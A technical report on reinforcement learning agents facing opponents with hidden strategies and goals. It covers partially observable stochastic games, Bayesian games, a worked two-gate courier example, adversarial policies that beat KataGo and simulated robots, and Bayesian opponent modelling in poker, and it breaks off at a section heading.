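# Learning agents in conflict with others whose strategies and goals are unknown

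## Agents, hidden information and unknown goals

A learning agent is a program that acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the actions that have brought more reward. Reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence that studies such programs, usually starts with a single agent in an environment whose rules don't change. Many real environments contain other agents with their own aims, such as rival bidders in an auction, poker players, or intruders probing a network. The reward for an action then depends on what those agents do. Most of the concepts for this case come from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices.

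The situation is hardest when the agents' aims conflict and the learner knows neither what the others want nor how they decide. It sees part of what they do and has to infer the rest. The literature calls the other agents "opponents", a usage that *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) traces to early work on competitive games such as chess. Researchers now use the word for any agent that a learner tries to predict, hostile or not. A rule of behaviour is called a "policy" in reinforcement learning and a "strategy" in game theory. This report uses "policy" for the learner and "strategy" for its opponents.

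### From one agent to many

In the simplest model, a Markov decision process, a single agent sees the full state of its environment. At each step the agent picks an action and receives a reward, and the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the action. If the agent sees only an observation, a signal that may be noisy or incomplete, the model becomes a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. For example, a robot that navigates with a poor camera faces a POMDP.

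Game theorists come to the same place from the other side. Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, start from a single simultaneous choice by several players (a normal-form game), then repeat it, then add a changing state, which gives a stochastic game. Restricting what each player sees of that state gives the partially observable stochastic game, or POSG. Bernstein, Hansen and colleagues (2004), in *Dynamic Programming for Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, define it by seven parts:

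- I, the set of agents;
- S, the set of states;
- b₀, the probability of each state at the start;
- Aᵢ, the actions open to agent i;
- Oᵢ, the observations that agent i can receive;
- P(s′, o | s, a), the probability that the joint action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′ and to the joint observation o, which contains one observation for each agent;
- Rᵢ(s, a), the reward of agent i, which depends on the state and on everybody's actions.

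At each stage of a partially observable stochastic game (POSG), all agents act at once, and then each receives its own reward and observation. An agent learns about the others' actions only through these rewards and observations. Each agent tries to maximize the sum of its own rewards. A POSG with one agent is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). A POSG with two agents whose rewards always add up to zero is a zero-sum game. Most conflicts are general-sum games, in which the agents' interests conflict in some ways and align in others.

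The model is old, and current work on very different systems still uses it. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) takes it from a 1953 paper by the mathematician Harold Kuhn, and *SOM* (2026), a method for agents built on language models to represent their opponents, starts from the same definition. The versions differ in details that can matter. In the co-player paper, an agent's record of play includes its own past rewards. In *Orchestrating Level-K Policies Against Unknown Opponents in Partially-Observable Dynamic Games* (Kalanther, Bharvirkar and colleagues, 2026), agents act only on past observations and actions. A reward often reveals what the opponent did, so a learner that sees its rewards may know much more than one that does not.

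An agent's history, h, is the record of what it has seen and done so far. A policy, or strategy, π(a | h), gives the probability of each action a after each history h. An opponent that studies the learner and changes its behaviour in response still has a strategy, because its rule for changing is also a function of its history.

Game theory represents hidden information with information sets, each containing all the situations that a player cannot tell apart when it must act. In chess every information set contains a single position, while in poker it contains one situation for every hand that the opponents might hold. In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) notes that if a player forgets nothing, grouping the possible courses of play by information set gives the same groups as grouping them by the player's history of actions and observations. A policy can therefore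 assign action probabilities to either.

### Best responses and beliefs

Suppose the strategies of all the others are known, and write σ₋ᵢ for them. A best response of agent i is any policy π with

Vᵢ(π, σ₋ᵢ) ≥ Vᵢ(π′, σ₋ᵢ) for every other policy π′,

where V is the expected total reward. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each agent, in which each is a best response to the rest, so that nobody gains by changing alone. There may be several. If everyone drives on the left, no driver gains by switching to the right, and the same holds with the sides exchanged. Knowing that others play an equilibrium does not tell a newcomer which one.

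Bernstein and colleagues point out that σ₋ᵢ can also stand for what agent i believes about the others' strategies, since all agents choose at the same time. Agent i calculates its best response the same way in both cases, but if its belief is wrong, that response may earn very little.

A belief is a probability distribution over what the learner cannot see. In a POMDP it covers the states, and Bayes' rule keeps it up to date. After action a and observation o, the new probability of state s′ is proportional to

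Σₛ b(s) · P(s′, o | s, a).

With several agents, the learner cannot complete this calculation, because a is now the joint action and the learner knows only its own part of it. It also needs probabilities for the others' actions, and so for their strategies. Bernstein and colleagues therefore define an agent's belief over pairs of a state and the plans that the other agents might be following. Each agent holds its own belief because each has seen different things.

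The number of possible plans grows rapidly with the number of steps. A plan specifies a first action and then, for each observation that might follow, a plan for the remaining steps. With two actions and two observations, there are 2 plans for one step, 8 for two, 128 for three and 32,768 for four. Bernstein and colleagues tested a planning program on a problem of this size, in which two transmitters share a radio channel. A program that kept every plan ran out of memory after three steps. Their program discarded plans that could never be the better choice and completed a fourth step with about 1% of the plans left. The difficulty arose without any hostility between the transmitters, which had a common goal.

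### Ignorance of the state, the strategy and the goal

A poker player does not know the full state of the game, because the opponent's cards are hidden. The player may also not know the opponent's strategy, such as how often they bluff, and seeing their cards in one hand would not reveal it. The opponent's goal can be unknown too. Most players assume that an opponent wants to win chips, but if two players at the table collude, one may want to lose chips to the other.

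Agents with the same goal can use different strategies, as a pursuit game studied by Kalanther and colleagues shows. The pursuers do not know how deeply the evader reasons. A level-1 evader makes the best response to a naive pursuer, a level-2 evader to a level-1 pursuer, and so on. From level 1 onwards, every evader maximises the same reward function, but they act differently because each expects a different pursuer. Since a policy that works well against one level may do badly against another, pursuers that knew only the evader's goal would still not know how best to catch it.

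Agents with different goals can also act the same way. A colluder who wants to lose and a beginner who wants to win may both fold a strong hand, and someone who watches only that hand cannot tell them apart.

A learner that knew an opponent's full strategy, for every possible history, would not need to know the opponent's goal, because the strategy already determines how much each policy would earn the learner. But no learner can get the full strategy from data, which cover only the histories that have occurred. For other situations, the learner can use the opponent's goal, together with an assumption about how well the opponent pursues it, to estimate what the opponent would do. This is one reason why methods for modelling opponents predict different things. Albrecht and Stone list future actions, broad classes of behaviour such as "aggressive" or "defensive", and current goals and plans.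 A learner can use predicted actions directly in its planning. If it predicts only a class, it can choose a ready-made policy that is known to do well against that class.

### Harsanyi's types

Until the late 1960s, game theory offered little help with unknown goals because it dealt almost entirely with players who know the rules of the game, including what every outcome is worth to each player. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, called this complete information and considered the restriction a major defect, since firms, armies and negotiators rarely have such information. He also explained why progress had been slow. If two players don't know each other's payoffs, player 1's choice depends on what player 1 expects player 2's payoffs to be, on what player 1 thinks player 2 expects player 1's payoffs to be, and so on without end.

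Harsanyi avoids this regress in two steps. First, he reduces every kind of ignorance about the rules to ignorance about payoffs. For example, a general who does not know whether the enemy has a certain weapon can suppose that the enemy has it, but that the payoff from using it may be so low that the enemy never would. Second, he combines everything a player knows privately, including their own payoffs and their information about the others, into the player's type. A lottery assigns all the types before play begins. Each player sees only their own type, but everyone knows the odds of the lottery.

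In Harsanyi's example, two firms compete on price, and each is unsure of the other's costs and of how much the other knows about its own. In the converted game, chance picks each firm's costs and how well informed it is. Each firm sees its own draw and uses conditional probability to work out how likely each of its competitor's possible draws is. The firms now know the rules of the game but have not seen all of chance's moves, like card players who did not see the deal. This is a game of complete but imperfect information, which game theory already had tools to analyze.

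The result is now called a Bayesian game. In the notation of Manea's MIT lecture notes, *Bayesian Games*, player i with type tᵢ has a belief pᵢ(θ, t₋ᵢ | tᵢ) about the unknown payoff parameters θ and the other players' types. A strategy assigns an action to each type. In a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, each type's action is a best response under that type's belief, given the other players' strategies.

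Garrido-Merchán observes that reinforcement learning uses the same construction under another name, adding a decision process's unknown parameter to the state as a part that the agent cannot see. An unknown goal becomes a hidden part of the state, which chance fixes at the start. The conversion still leaves the others' strategies unknown. Harsanyi conceded that the new game is "only a partial answer", because one must still find out what each type will do in it. Equilibrium analysis makes an assumption about how the others play, which a learner facing a real opponent may have no grounds to make. Harsanyi's definitions also make the converted game equivalent to the original only from the standpoint of one player, with that player's view of the payoffs and beliefs, so the opponent may be working from a different game.

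### The common prior

If everyone knows the lottery's odds, all beliefs about types must come from a single distribution, the common prior. This is a strong assumption, since it means players' beliefs can differ only because they have seen different draws. Formally, there must be one distribution π such that pᵢ(· | tᵢ) = π(· | tᵢ) for every type tᵢ of every player i.

Even in ordinary circumstances, agents' beliefs may not all come from a single lottery over their types. Suppose two negotiators, Anna and Ben, are each either tough or soft. Anna thinks their types tend to match, so she gives a probability of 3/4 to Ben being tough if she is tough, and 1/4 if she is soft. Ben thinks the types are independent and gives a probability of 1/2 to Anna being tough, whatever his own type. Neither view is absurd, but no single lottery can produce both, because Anna's beliefs require the types to be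 correlated and Ben's rule that out.

Hellman and Samet (2012), in *How common are common priors?*, show that such failures are typical when several players have private types. For example, if Anna and Ben have two types each, and each type holds one probability about the other player's type, it takes four numbers to describe their beliefs. A lottery over the four combinations of types has only three free numbers, so the beliefs that fit some lottery form a thin surface in the space of all possible beliefs. Nyarko (2010), in *Most games violate the common priors doctrine*, proves that this surface has measure zero, so beliefs picked at random would almost surely fit no lottery.

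Two players who have watched the same long run of cases may well agree on the odds, so these theorems show how demanding the common prior assumption is, but not how often it holds. Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists let people have their own tastes but not their own probabilities. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by 'Bayesian' Players, Part III* (1968), Harsanyi held that a common distribution is the right default unless there are special reasons against it. He also reported a variant, due to the economist Reinhard Selten, that treats every type as a separate player and works even without a common prior.

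A learner can compute a best response using only its own prior over types and some idea of what each type does. The common prior becomes important when the learner tries to derive what each type does from equilibrium, because it then also needs the opponent's beliefs, which the common prior supplies.

### The courier game

A small game has most of these features. A courier must pass through one of two gates, L or R. Another agent chooses a gate at the same time, without seeing the courier's choice. The courier earns 10 by going through L and 6 by going through R, but nothing if the other agent is at the same gate.

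| Courier's reward | Other agent at L | Other agent at R |
|---|---|---|
| Courier chooses L | 0 | 10 |
| Courier chooses R | 6 | 0 |

The other agent is either a rival or neutral. A rival receives the negative of the courier's reward, which makes the game against it zero-sum. A neutral agent is at L with probability 0.2 and at R with probability 0.8, whatever the courier does. Only the other agent knows its type, and the courier assigns probability p to it being a rival.

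As a POSG, the game has two agents, two states ("rival" and "neutral") and two actions for each agent. The other agent observes the state before it acts, while the courier observes nothing. The courier therefore has a single information set, which contains four situations: a rival or a neutral agent, at L or at R. If the two meet repeatedly, the other agent keeps the type that chance first drew. The common prior causes no problem here because only the other agent has a private type, so the game contains no other belief about types that could conflict with p.

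The neutral agent has no stake in where the courier goes. Even if it had a constant payoff, every choice would suit it equally well, so the rules have to set the figure of 0.2. The rival has a goal, but the rules do not specify its strategy. If the courier learns its reward after each round, it also learns where the other agent stood, because a reward of zero means they were at the same gate and any other reward means they were at opposite gates. It still does not see the other agent's type, and a rival that chose L with probability 0.2, independently in each round, would produce the same kind of record as a neutral agent.

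## How another agent's objective defeats a policy that was optimal alone

When the courier is alone, gate L gives a reward of 10 and gate R gives 6, so the optimal policy is to go through L every time. Once a rival expects this and occupies L, the same policy earns 0, even though the courier is still right that L is worth more than R when it is empty.

The word "optimal" leaves out a condition. A policy is optimal for a particular decision process, and in a game the other agents' strategies are part of that process. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, spell this out for two players. If one player's strategy σ stays fixed, the game becomes an ordinary Markov decision process for the other player, with

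T′(s, a) = T(s, a, b) and R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, b, s′),

where T gives the probabilities of the next state s′, and b is the action that σ picks in state s. A reinforcement learning program can solve this process without knowing that it contains another player, and what it finds is a best response to σ. If the other player switches strategy, the learner faces a different process, in which its old solution may be worth very little.

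In the courier game, let y be the probability that the other agent is at L. Going through L earns 10(1 − y) on average and going through R earns 6y, so L is the better gate only when y is below 0.625. Against the neutral agent, with y = 0.2, L earns 8 and R earns 1.2.

### Three routes to failure

An opponent may already occupy what the policy needs, even if it has no interest in the learner. An agent that happened to stand at L with probability 0.7 would cut the courier's earnings there to 3 and make R, at 4.2, the better choice. A learner usually detects this from its rewards, because the obstacle stays where it is. The damage can be much worse when an opponent chooses what to take away. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) examines agents that learned small poker games by self-play, or practising against copies of themselves. An adversary then removed some of the actions they relied on. In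 one test on a version of Leduc poker, the agents' average reward fell from −0.06 before the attack to −1.9 after 25 rounds of it.

The opponent may also observe the policy and respond to it. It doesn't need the learner's code, since a record of past trips through L is enough. Against a rival that knows the policy, any fixed choice of gate earns the courier 0. But knowing the policy doesn't always reveal the action. The rival chooses at the same moment as the courier, so if the courier picks a gate by tossing a coin, the rival can still guess wrong even if it knows the odds.

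The remaining way an opponent can defeat the policy is by learning at the same time as the learner. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) points out that standard reinforcement learning improves a policy's performance on past data. This works if the environment doesn't change, but other learners do change, so the data go out of date while the learner is fitting its policy to them. *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (Liu, Wang and Jin, 2022) gives the example of a rock-paper-scissors opponent who plays rock for the first half of a match and paper for the second. A learner that settles on paper early will win almost every round in the first half and draw every round in the second.

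The courier can have the same problem. Suppose the courier starts at L and the rival at R, and each then chooses the best reply to what the other did in the previous round.

| Round | Courier | Rival | Reward the courier expected | Reward it got |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | L | R | – | 10 |
| 2 | L | L | 10 | 0 |
| 3 | R | L | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | R | R | 6 | 0 |
| 5 | L | R | 10 | 10 |

Round 5 repeats round 1, and the cycle continues forever. From round 2 onwards, every choice the courier makes is optimal given its latest data. Based on those data, it should expect to earn an average of 8, but it earns an average of 4. If the rival worked out the courier's rule, it could switch gates every round, and the courier would earn nothing.

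### What the courier can guarantee

A courier that randomises can do better than 0 even if the rival knows its policy. Let x be the probability that it chooses L. With the rival at L, the courier earns only on its trips through R, which bring in 6(1 − x) on average. With the rival at R, it earns 10x. A well-informed rival will pick whichever figure is smaller. Raising x increases one and lowers the other, so the courier does best where they are equal:

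10x = 6(1 − x), which gives x = 6/16 = 0.375.

Its average reward is then 10 × 0.375 = 3.75, wherever the rival stands.

The rival wants the larger of the courier's two gate payoffs, 10(1 − y) and 6y, to be as small as possible, so it makes them equal too. Solving 10(1 − y) = 6y gives y = 10/16 = 0.625, and each gate then earns the courier 3.75. Game theorists call these equations indifference conditions, because each player mixes its actions so that the other's options are equally good.

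The courier uses gate L less often even though it offers the larger reward. Because of that reward, the rival guards L most of the time, and occasional trips through it are enough to penalize the rival for leaving it unguarded.

The figure of 3.75 is the courier's security value against a rival, the most it can guarantee itself on average whatever the other agent does. In symbols,

v = max over π of min over σ of V(π, σ).

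The exploitability of a policy is the distance between this guarantee and the policy's own worst case:

e(π) = v − min over σ of V(π, σ).

A courier that always chooses L earns 0 in the worst case, so its exploitability is 3.75. A courier that tosses a fair coin earns 3 if the rival stands at L and 5 if the rival stands at R, so its worst case is 3 and its exploitability is 0.75. The mix with x = 0.375 has an exploitability of 0.

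Without randomising, a great deal depends on who has to commit first. If the courier must name its gate, the rival goes there and the courier gets 0. If the rival must name a gate, it names L and the courier takes 6 at R. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that randomising closes this gap in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many actions. According to this result, the minimax theorem,

max over π of min over σ of V(π, σ) = min over σ of max over π of V(π, σ).

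A player with a security policy could therefore reveal it without losing anything. Liu and colleagues state the corresponding theorem for zero-sum Markov games, where the state changes during play, and note that all Nash equilibria of such a game have the same value.

Against the neutral agent, the 0.375 mix still earns 3.75, while always choosing L earns 8. If the courier believes that it faces a rival with probability p, and assumes that a rival would know its policy, then always choosing L earns 8(1 − p). This is the best policy when p is below about 0.53, and the mix is better above that.

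### Opponents with something to lose

In a general-sum game the learner can still calculate a security value, but it is a poorer guide. Suppose two drivers approach each other on a narrow road, and each gets 1 if both keep left or both keep right, and 0 if they crash. A driver can guarantee an average of 0.5 by choosing a side at random, but gets 1 in either of the obvious equilibria. Always keeping left has an exploitability of 0.5 by the definition above, because an oncoming driver could keep right, yet it is the right policy in Britain, where drivers keep left.

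Worst-case reasoning assumes an opponent willing to do anything to hurt the learner, but outside zero-sum games most opponents have losses of their own to consider. Gleave and colleagues therefore kept to zero-sum games, noting that in a collaborative game such as driving, even the optimal policy may be exploitable. A driver who exploits it by causing a crash is in the crash too. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) examines this problem in adversarial training, in which a learner practises against an opponent rewarded for lowering the learner's reward. Outside zero-sum games, such an opponent may act against its own interests in the underlying game, which the paper calls self-sabotage. The learner then prepares for behaviour it would never meet in a rational opponent.

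A learner in a zero-sum game knows its opponent's goal from its own rewards, but in a general-sum game it has to find out what the opponent wants before it can tell which threats to take seriously.

### Adversarial policies in simulated contests

Exploitability is easy to calculate for a game with two gates, but nobody can calculate it for Go, which has about 10¹⁷² possible positions. Researchers instead train an opponent against a fixed policy and count how often the opponent wins. This gives a lower bound on exploitability, since a better opponent might win more often. They call the opponent's strategy an adversarial policy and the agent under attack the victim.

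Gleave and colleagues attacked simulated robots in four contests: a penalty shootout, a race in which a blocker tries to stop a runner, and sumo wrestling with humanoid or four-legged bodies. Other researchers had trained the victims by self-play for between 680 million and 1,360 million time steps. The adversary could observe the victim's actions without limit but could not inspect its neural network, and the victim did not learn during the attack. The adversary needed 20 million time steps of training, less than 3% of what the victims had received.

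In the race, the adversary won 86% of the time, compared with 47% for a normal blocker. The adversary lay contorted on the ground the whole time, and the runner fell over without being touched.

To find out why, the researchers replaced the runner's view of the opponent with a constant. Without this view, the runner beat the adversary 99% of the time, but it lost 78% of races against a normal blocker, up from 47%. The adversary had evidently been winning because of what the runner saw. More information never makes an ideal Bayesian reasoner do worse on average, so the runner was not making good use of what it saw.

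Gleave and colleagues also tested whether any strange opponent would confuse the victims, using opponents that moved at random or not at all. These won less than 1% of the time in the race and in sumo, so strangeness alone doesn't explain the victims' losses there. They won 30% to 50% of penalty shootouts, where strangeness may account for part of the effect. The attack's success varied with the victim and the type of body. In humanoid sumo, where falling over means losing, the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of its attempts to tackle the adversary, but against two others the adversary won only 62% and 45% of the time, less often than ordinary opponents did. The adversary did much worse with four-legged bodies, which gave it fewer joints to pose.

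### The attacks on KataGo

The simulated robots were not especially good at their sports, so their weakness might have come from a lack of skill. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested this explanation in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* on KataGo, a free Go program that plays far above human level. KataGo learns by self-play and chooses moves by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The number of "visits" measures how much it searches.

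The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its internal weights. They kept the network fixed and trained an adversary on games against it. When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. This gave the attackers about as much information about KataGo's policy as an opponent can have.

The researchers' first adversary was trained with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it beat KataGo without search in 99.9% of games. It won by tricking KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the games' computer rules. The researchers then forbade KataGo to pass until passing could no longer change the result, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

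Repeating the attack on the patched program produced a very different adversary, trained with 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. The new adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. It won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search. It also won about 97% of games against an unpatched KataGo with 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans. At ten million visits, where a single move can take over an hour on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before.

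This "cyclic" adversary is a bad Go player, and amateurs beat it. Without further training, it won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. A Go expert on the research team had more success with its strategy, learning it from the game records and winning more than 90% of games against a highly ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert won even after giving the bot nine handicap stones, a head start with which a human professional would expect to beat anyone.

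Nine stones is startling compared with what ordinary play achieves. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, lost the first game heavily but beat KataGo by two games to one, as 강 (2026) reported in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*. Shin, not KataGo, had a head start of two stones. He also had five hours for each game, while KataGo had 20 seconds for each move and could not calculate during his turns, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026).

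### Attempts at defence

Defending against an adversary that has stopped learning is easy. Gleave and colleagues trained their runner against the adversary that had beaten it, and the adversary's win rate dropped to around 10%. But when they trained a new adversary from scratch against the retrained runner, it won at least as often as the old one had, this time by tripping the runner up.

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won fewer than one game in 50 against the updated network, even when the network searched only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues found that after more training against the new networks, the adversary won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

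Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defenses against such attacks in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first was KataGo's continuing training on cyclic positions. The second was nine rounds of training in which a victim learned to beat the latest adversary and an adversary then learned to beat the improved victim. The third was a new Go program built on a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case KataGo's usual design caused its trouble with large rings. A newly trained cyclic adversary beat each of these defenses.

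| Victim | Visits per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on cyclic positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on more of them | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI, reports that the adversary won only 27% of games against the December 2023 network when KataGo used 65,536 visits. Another adversary, trained separately against the nine-round victim, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, though training it took less than 5% of the compute used to train the victim. The December 2023 network also had a weakness that did not involve rings. A further adversary won 91% of games at 512 visits by getting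 KataGo to give up two stones for no reason.

Later work has made Go networks harder to exploit, but has not shown that they are secure. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined transformer layers with conventional ones. On 24 game records from the original cyclic adversary, their network cut the estimated chance of a successful attack from 70% to 24%. This is a clear improvement against an old attack, but KataGo's history suggests caution about new ones. KataGo gained transformer networks in 2026. *transformers are here better analysis for everyone*, an announcement by AI Sensei, which sells Go analysis, reports stronger play and fewer misreadings of complicated fights, but gives no results against adversaries.

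The Chinese champion Ke Jie evidently considers the problem unsolved. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (August 2026) reported Ke saying in a livestream that people can beat top Go programs by playing chaotically and "acting stupid", even when the program receives nine handicap stones. Ke didn't name a current version of any program, so the remark is weak evidence about the newest networks.

Outside Go, attackers have also continued to overcome new defences. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses neutral agents, which are on neither side of a contest, as the attackers. Retraining the victims against a fixed group of these agents did not protect them once the attackers had also retrained and changed in number. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a test of several training methods, including League and PSRO, which train a learner against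 a population of opponents. Nearly all the policies from two-player training were harder to exploit than one trained for a single player. However, a newly trained opponent still learned to win more than half its games against every one of them, so none was at a Nash equilibrium.

### Gaps in training or conflict?

A natural objection is that this has little to do with conflict. On this view, KataGo misjudges rings because few appeared in its training, and a better-trained program would not lose.

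The courier game helps to separate the two explanations. The courier earns 10 alone, but can guarantee only 3.75 against a rival that knows its policy. Training cannot recover the missing 6.25, because the rival's goal causes that loss. A courier that always chooses L also loses the remaining 3.75. This further loss is due to exploitability, and better training can remove it.

Better play could prevent most of KataGo's losses to the cyclic adversary. Go has no hidden information and no simultaneous moves, so a perfect player would not have to randomise. If it played each colour equally often, it would win at least half its games against anyone. A program that loses 97% of them therefore has an exploitability of at least 47 percentage points, all of it due to its own mistakes. Tseng and colleagues also suspect the training. They ruled out KataGo's usual network design and consider self-play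 a likely cause, since a program that only meets an opponent with its own strength and habits has little reason to explore. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) supports this with evidence from Connect Four and Chomp, which are small enough for a computer to solve exactly. Programs trained in KataGo's general style played these games strongly but missed moves that perfect play required. Training them with information from the exact solutions closed much of the gap.

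So the reply is right about where the mistakes come from. It leaves out what makes them expensive. Write c(h) for the average cost of the learner's mistake after history h. Its total expected loss from mistakes is then

Σₕ P(h | π, σ) · c(h),

where the probability of each history depends on the opponent's strategy σ as well as on π. Self-play reduces this sum for opponents that resemble the learner. A mistake in a position that such opponents almost never produce adds next to nothing, and training has little reason to correct it. An adversary chooses σ to make exactly those positions common. KataGo's weakness could lie unused for years for this reason: the program had been public since 2019, with professionals among its users, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited it before them.

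It is uncertain whether more training would fully protect KataGo against attacks. Wang and colleagues thought it plausible that, with much more adversarial training, finding attacks would take too much computing to be feasible. Tseng and colleagues found that learning to resist a known attack took little computing, while finding each new one took 18 times as much. Faster ways of finding attacks would therefore let a victim practise against many more of them. But their victim did not generalise well from one ring to another, even where the difference would hardly matter to a human player. If that continues, a victim could need to practise against a very large number of attacks.

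All of these attackers also trained against a victim whose policy was fixed, an advantage that real opponents may lack. Tseng and colleagues suggest letting the victim keep learning during an attack. It would then try to infer the attacker's strategy from their games alone, whereas the attacks on KataGo depended on having a copy of KataGo's network.

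## Estimating a hidden strategy from partial observations

A learner that can't practise against a copy of its opponent has only a record of their past encounters. If that record is complete and the opponent's strategy never changes, the learner can estimate the strategy mostly by counting. *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2025) describes the usual method, in which the learner counts how often the opponent chooses each action in each situation where it has to act. With more observations, each action's share of the choices in a situation approaches its true probability.

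This doesn't work in poker, because a player who folds doesn't show their cards, so the learner doesn't know which tally to add the fold to.

### Adding up the hidden histories

Ganzfried and Sun (2016), in *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games*, study the problem in a tiny poker game. The learner always holds a queen. The opponent holds a king or a jack with equal probability and bets either $10 or $1, after which the learner calls or folds. Suppose that the opponent never shows its card. If it bets big with probability k when it has a king and j when it has a jack, then

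P(big bet) = ½k + ½j.

Two hidden histories fit what the learner saw, and the probability of the observation is the sum of theirs. The same holds in any game. Call one complete run of the game, such as a hand of poker, a play. Let z be everything that happens in a play, and o what the learner has observed by the end of it. Then

P(o | π, σ) = Σ π(z) · d(z) · σ(z), summed over every z that fits o.

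Here π(z) is the product of the probabilities of the learner's own actions along z, d(z) is the product for chance events such as the deal, and σ(z) is the product for the opponent's actions. The learner remembers what it did, so π(z) is the same for every z in the sum and can move outside it:

P(o | π, σ) = π(o) · fₒ(σ), where fₒ(σ) = Σ d(z) · σ(z).

*Scalable Opponent Strategy Estimation in Imperfect-Information Games* (Nguyen, Seo and Wang, 2026) bases its methods on this formula. The likelihood of a candidate strategy is the product of these probabilities over all recorded plays. π(o) cancels when the learner compares two candidates, so the comparison stays valid even if the learner changes its own policy between plays.

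Ganzfried and Sun work through one update. The learner starts with a prior worth 10 big bets and 3 small ones with a king, and 4 big bets and 9 small ones with a jack. Its estimate of j is therefore 4/13, or 0.308. The opponent now bets big. With probability 4/14 it had a jack, and the estimate should rise to 5/14. With probability 10/14 it had a king, and the estimate should stay at 4/13. The new estimate is

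4/14 · 5/14 + 10/14 · 4/13 = 0.322.

If the learner had seen a jack, the estimate would have risen to 0.357. So the learner still gains some information when the card stays hidden, though much less than when it sees the card. The exact calculation is quick with two possible cards, but the number of terms grows exponentially with the number of hands the opponent might hold, so it can't be used for full-sized poker.

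### The courier's belief

The courier of the earlier sections can use the same rule to judge whether it faces a rival. Suppose that a rival stands at L with probability 0.625 and a neutral agent with probability 0.2, and that the courier starts with a belief of 0.5 in each. It then meets the other agent at L:

P(rival | seen at L) = 0.5 · 0.625 / (0.5 · 0.625 + 0.5 · 0.2) = 0.758.

On another day the courier makes no trip and has only a report from a sensor that is right 80% of the time. If the sensor reports L, the agent may be at L with the sensor right, or at R with the sensor wrong. The probability of the report is

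- 0.8 · 0.625 + 0.2 · 0.375 = 0.575 if the agent is a rival;
- 0.8 · 0.2 + 0.2 · 0.8 = 0.32 if the agent is neutral.

If the courier's belief in a rival starts again at 0.5, the report raises it only to 0.575 / (0.575 + 0.32) = 0.642. Over a long run against a rival, about three such reports provide as much evidence as one sighting.

Whether the courier should change its behaviour after the update depends on how it expects a rival to act. If a rival keeps to 0.625, both gates are equally good against it, so the courier should choose L as long as there is any chance that the agent is neutral. If the courier expects a rival to work out its policy, the earlier threshold of about 0.53 applies, and either the sighting or the report alone would be enough to make it switch to the security mix.

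### Strategies that no data can separate

Two opponent strategies σ and σ′ are observationally equivalent if fₒ(σ) = fₒ(σ′) for every observation o the learner could make. The learner cannot tell such strategies apart, no matter how much data it collects or which policy it uses to collect it.

Nguyen and colleagues show that this does the learner no harm, provided that it sees its own reward at the end of each play. The reward is then a function u(o) of the observation, and the expected reward is

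V(π, σ) = Σₒ u(o) · π(o) · fₒ(σ).

This sum depends on the opponent's strategy only through fₒ. Every policy therefore earns the same against σ as against σ′, so the two strategies have the same best responses.

In a negotiation over hats and balls, the opponent may be equally likely to prefer either, and the learner may never find out which. The opponent's strategy has one set of offers and replies for each preference. If the two sets were swapped, the learner would see the same offers just as often as before and earn the same from them, so it can learn how to bargain with this opponent without learning what the opponent likes.

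The condition about rewards is essential. In Ganzfried and Sun's game, an honest opponent who bets big only with a king and a bluffer who bets big only with a jack both bet big half the time. If the learner sees neither the opponent's card nor its own winnings, the two opponents are equivalent, even though it should fold to the honest player's big bets and call the bluffer's. If it sees what it wins or loses by calling, it can tell which card the opponent had, so the two are no longer equivalent.

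An estimate can be useful without being exact. If the courier's estimate of how often the other agent is at L is off by 0.05, the courier loses at most 0.8 a round. It loses nothing if the estimate and the true figure are on the same side of 0.625, the point where the better gate changes.

### Working from a library of strategies

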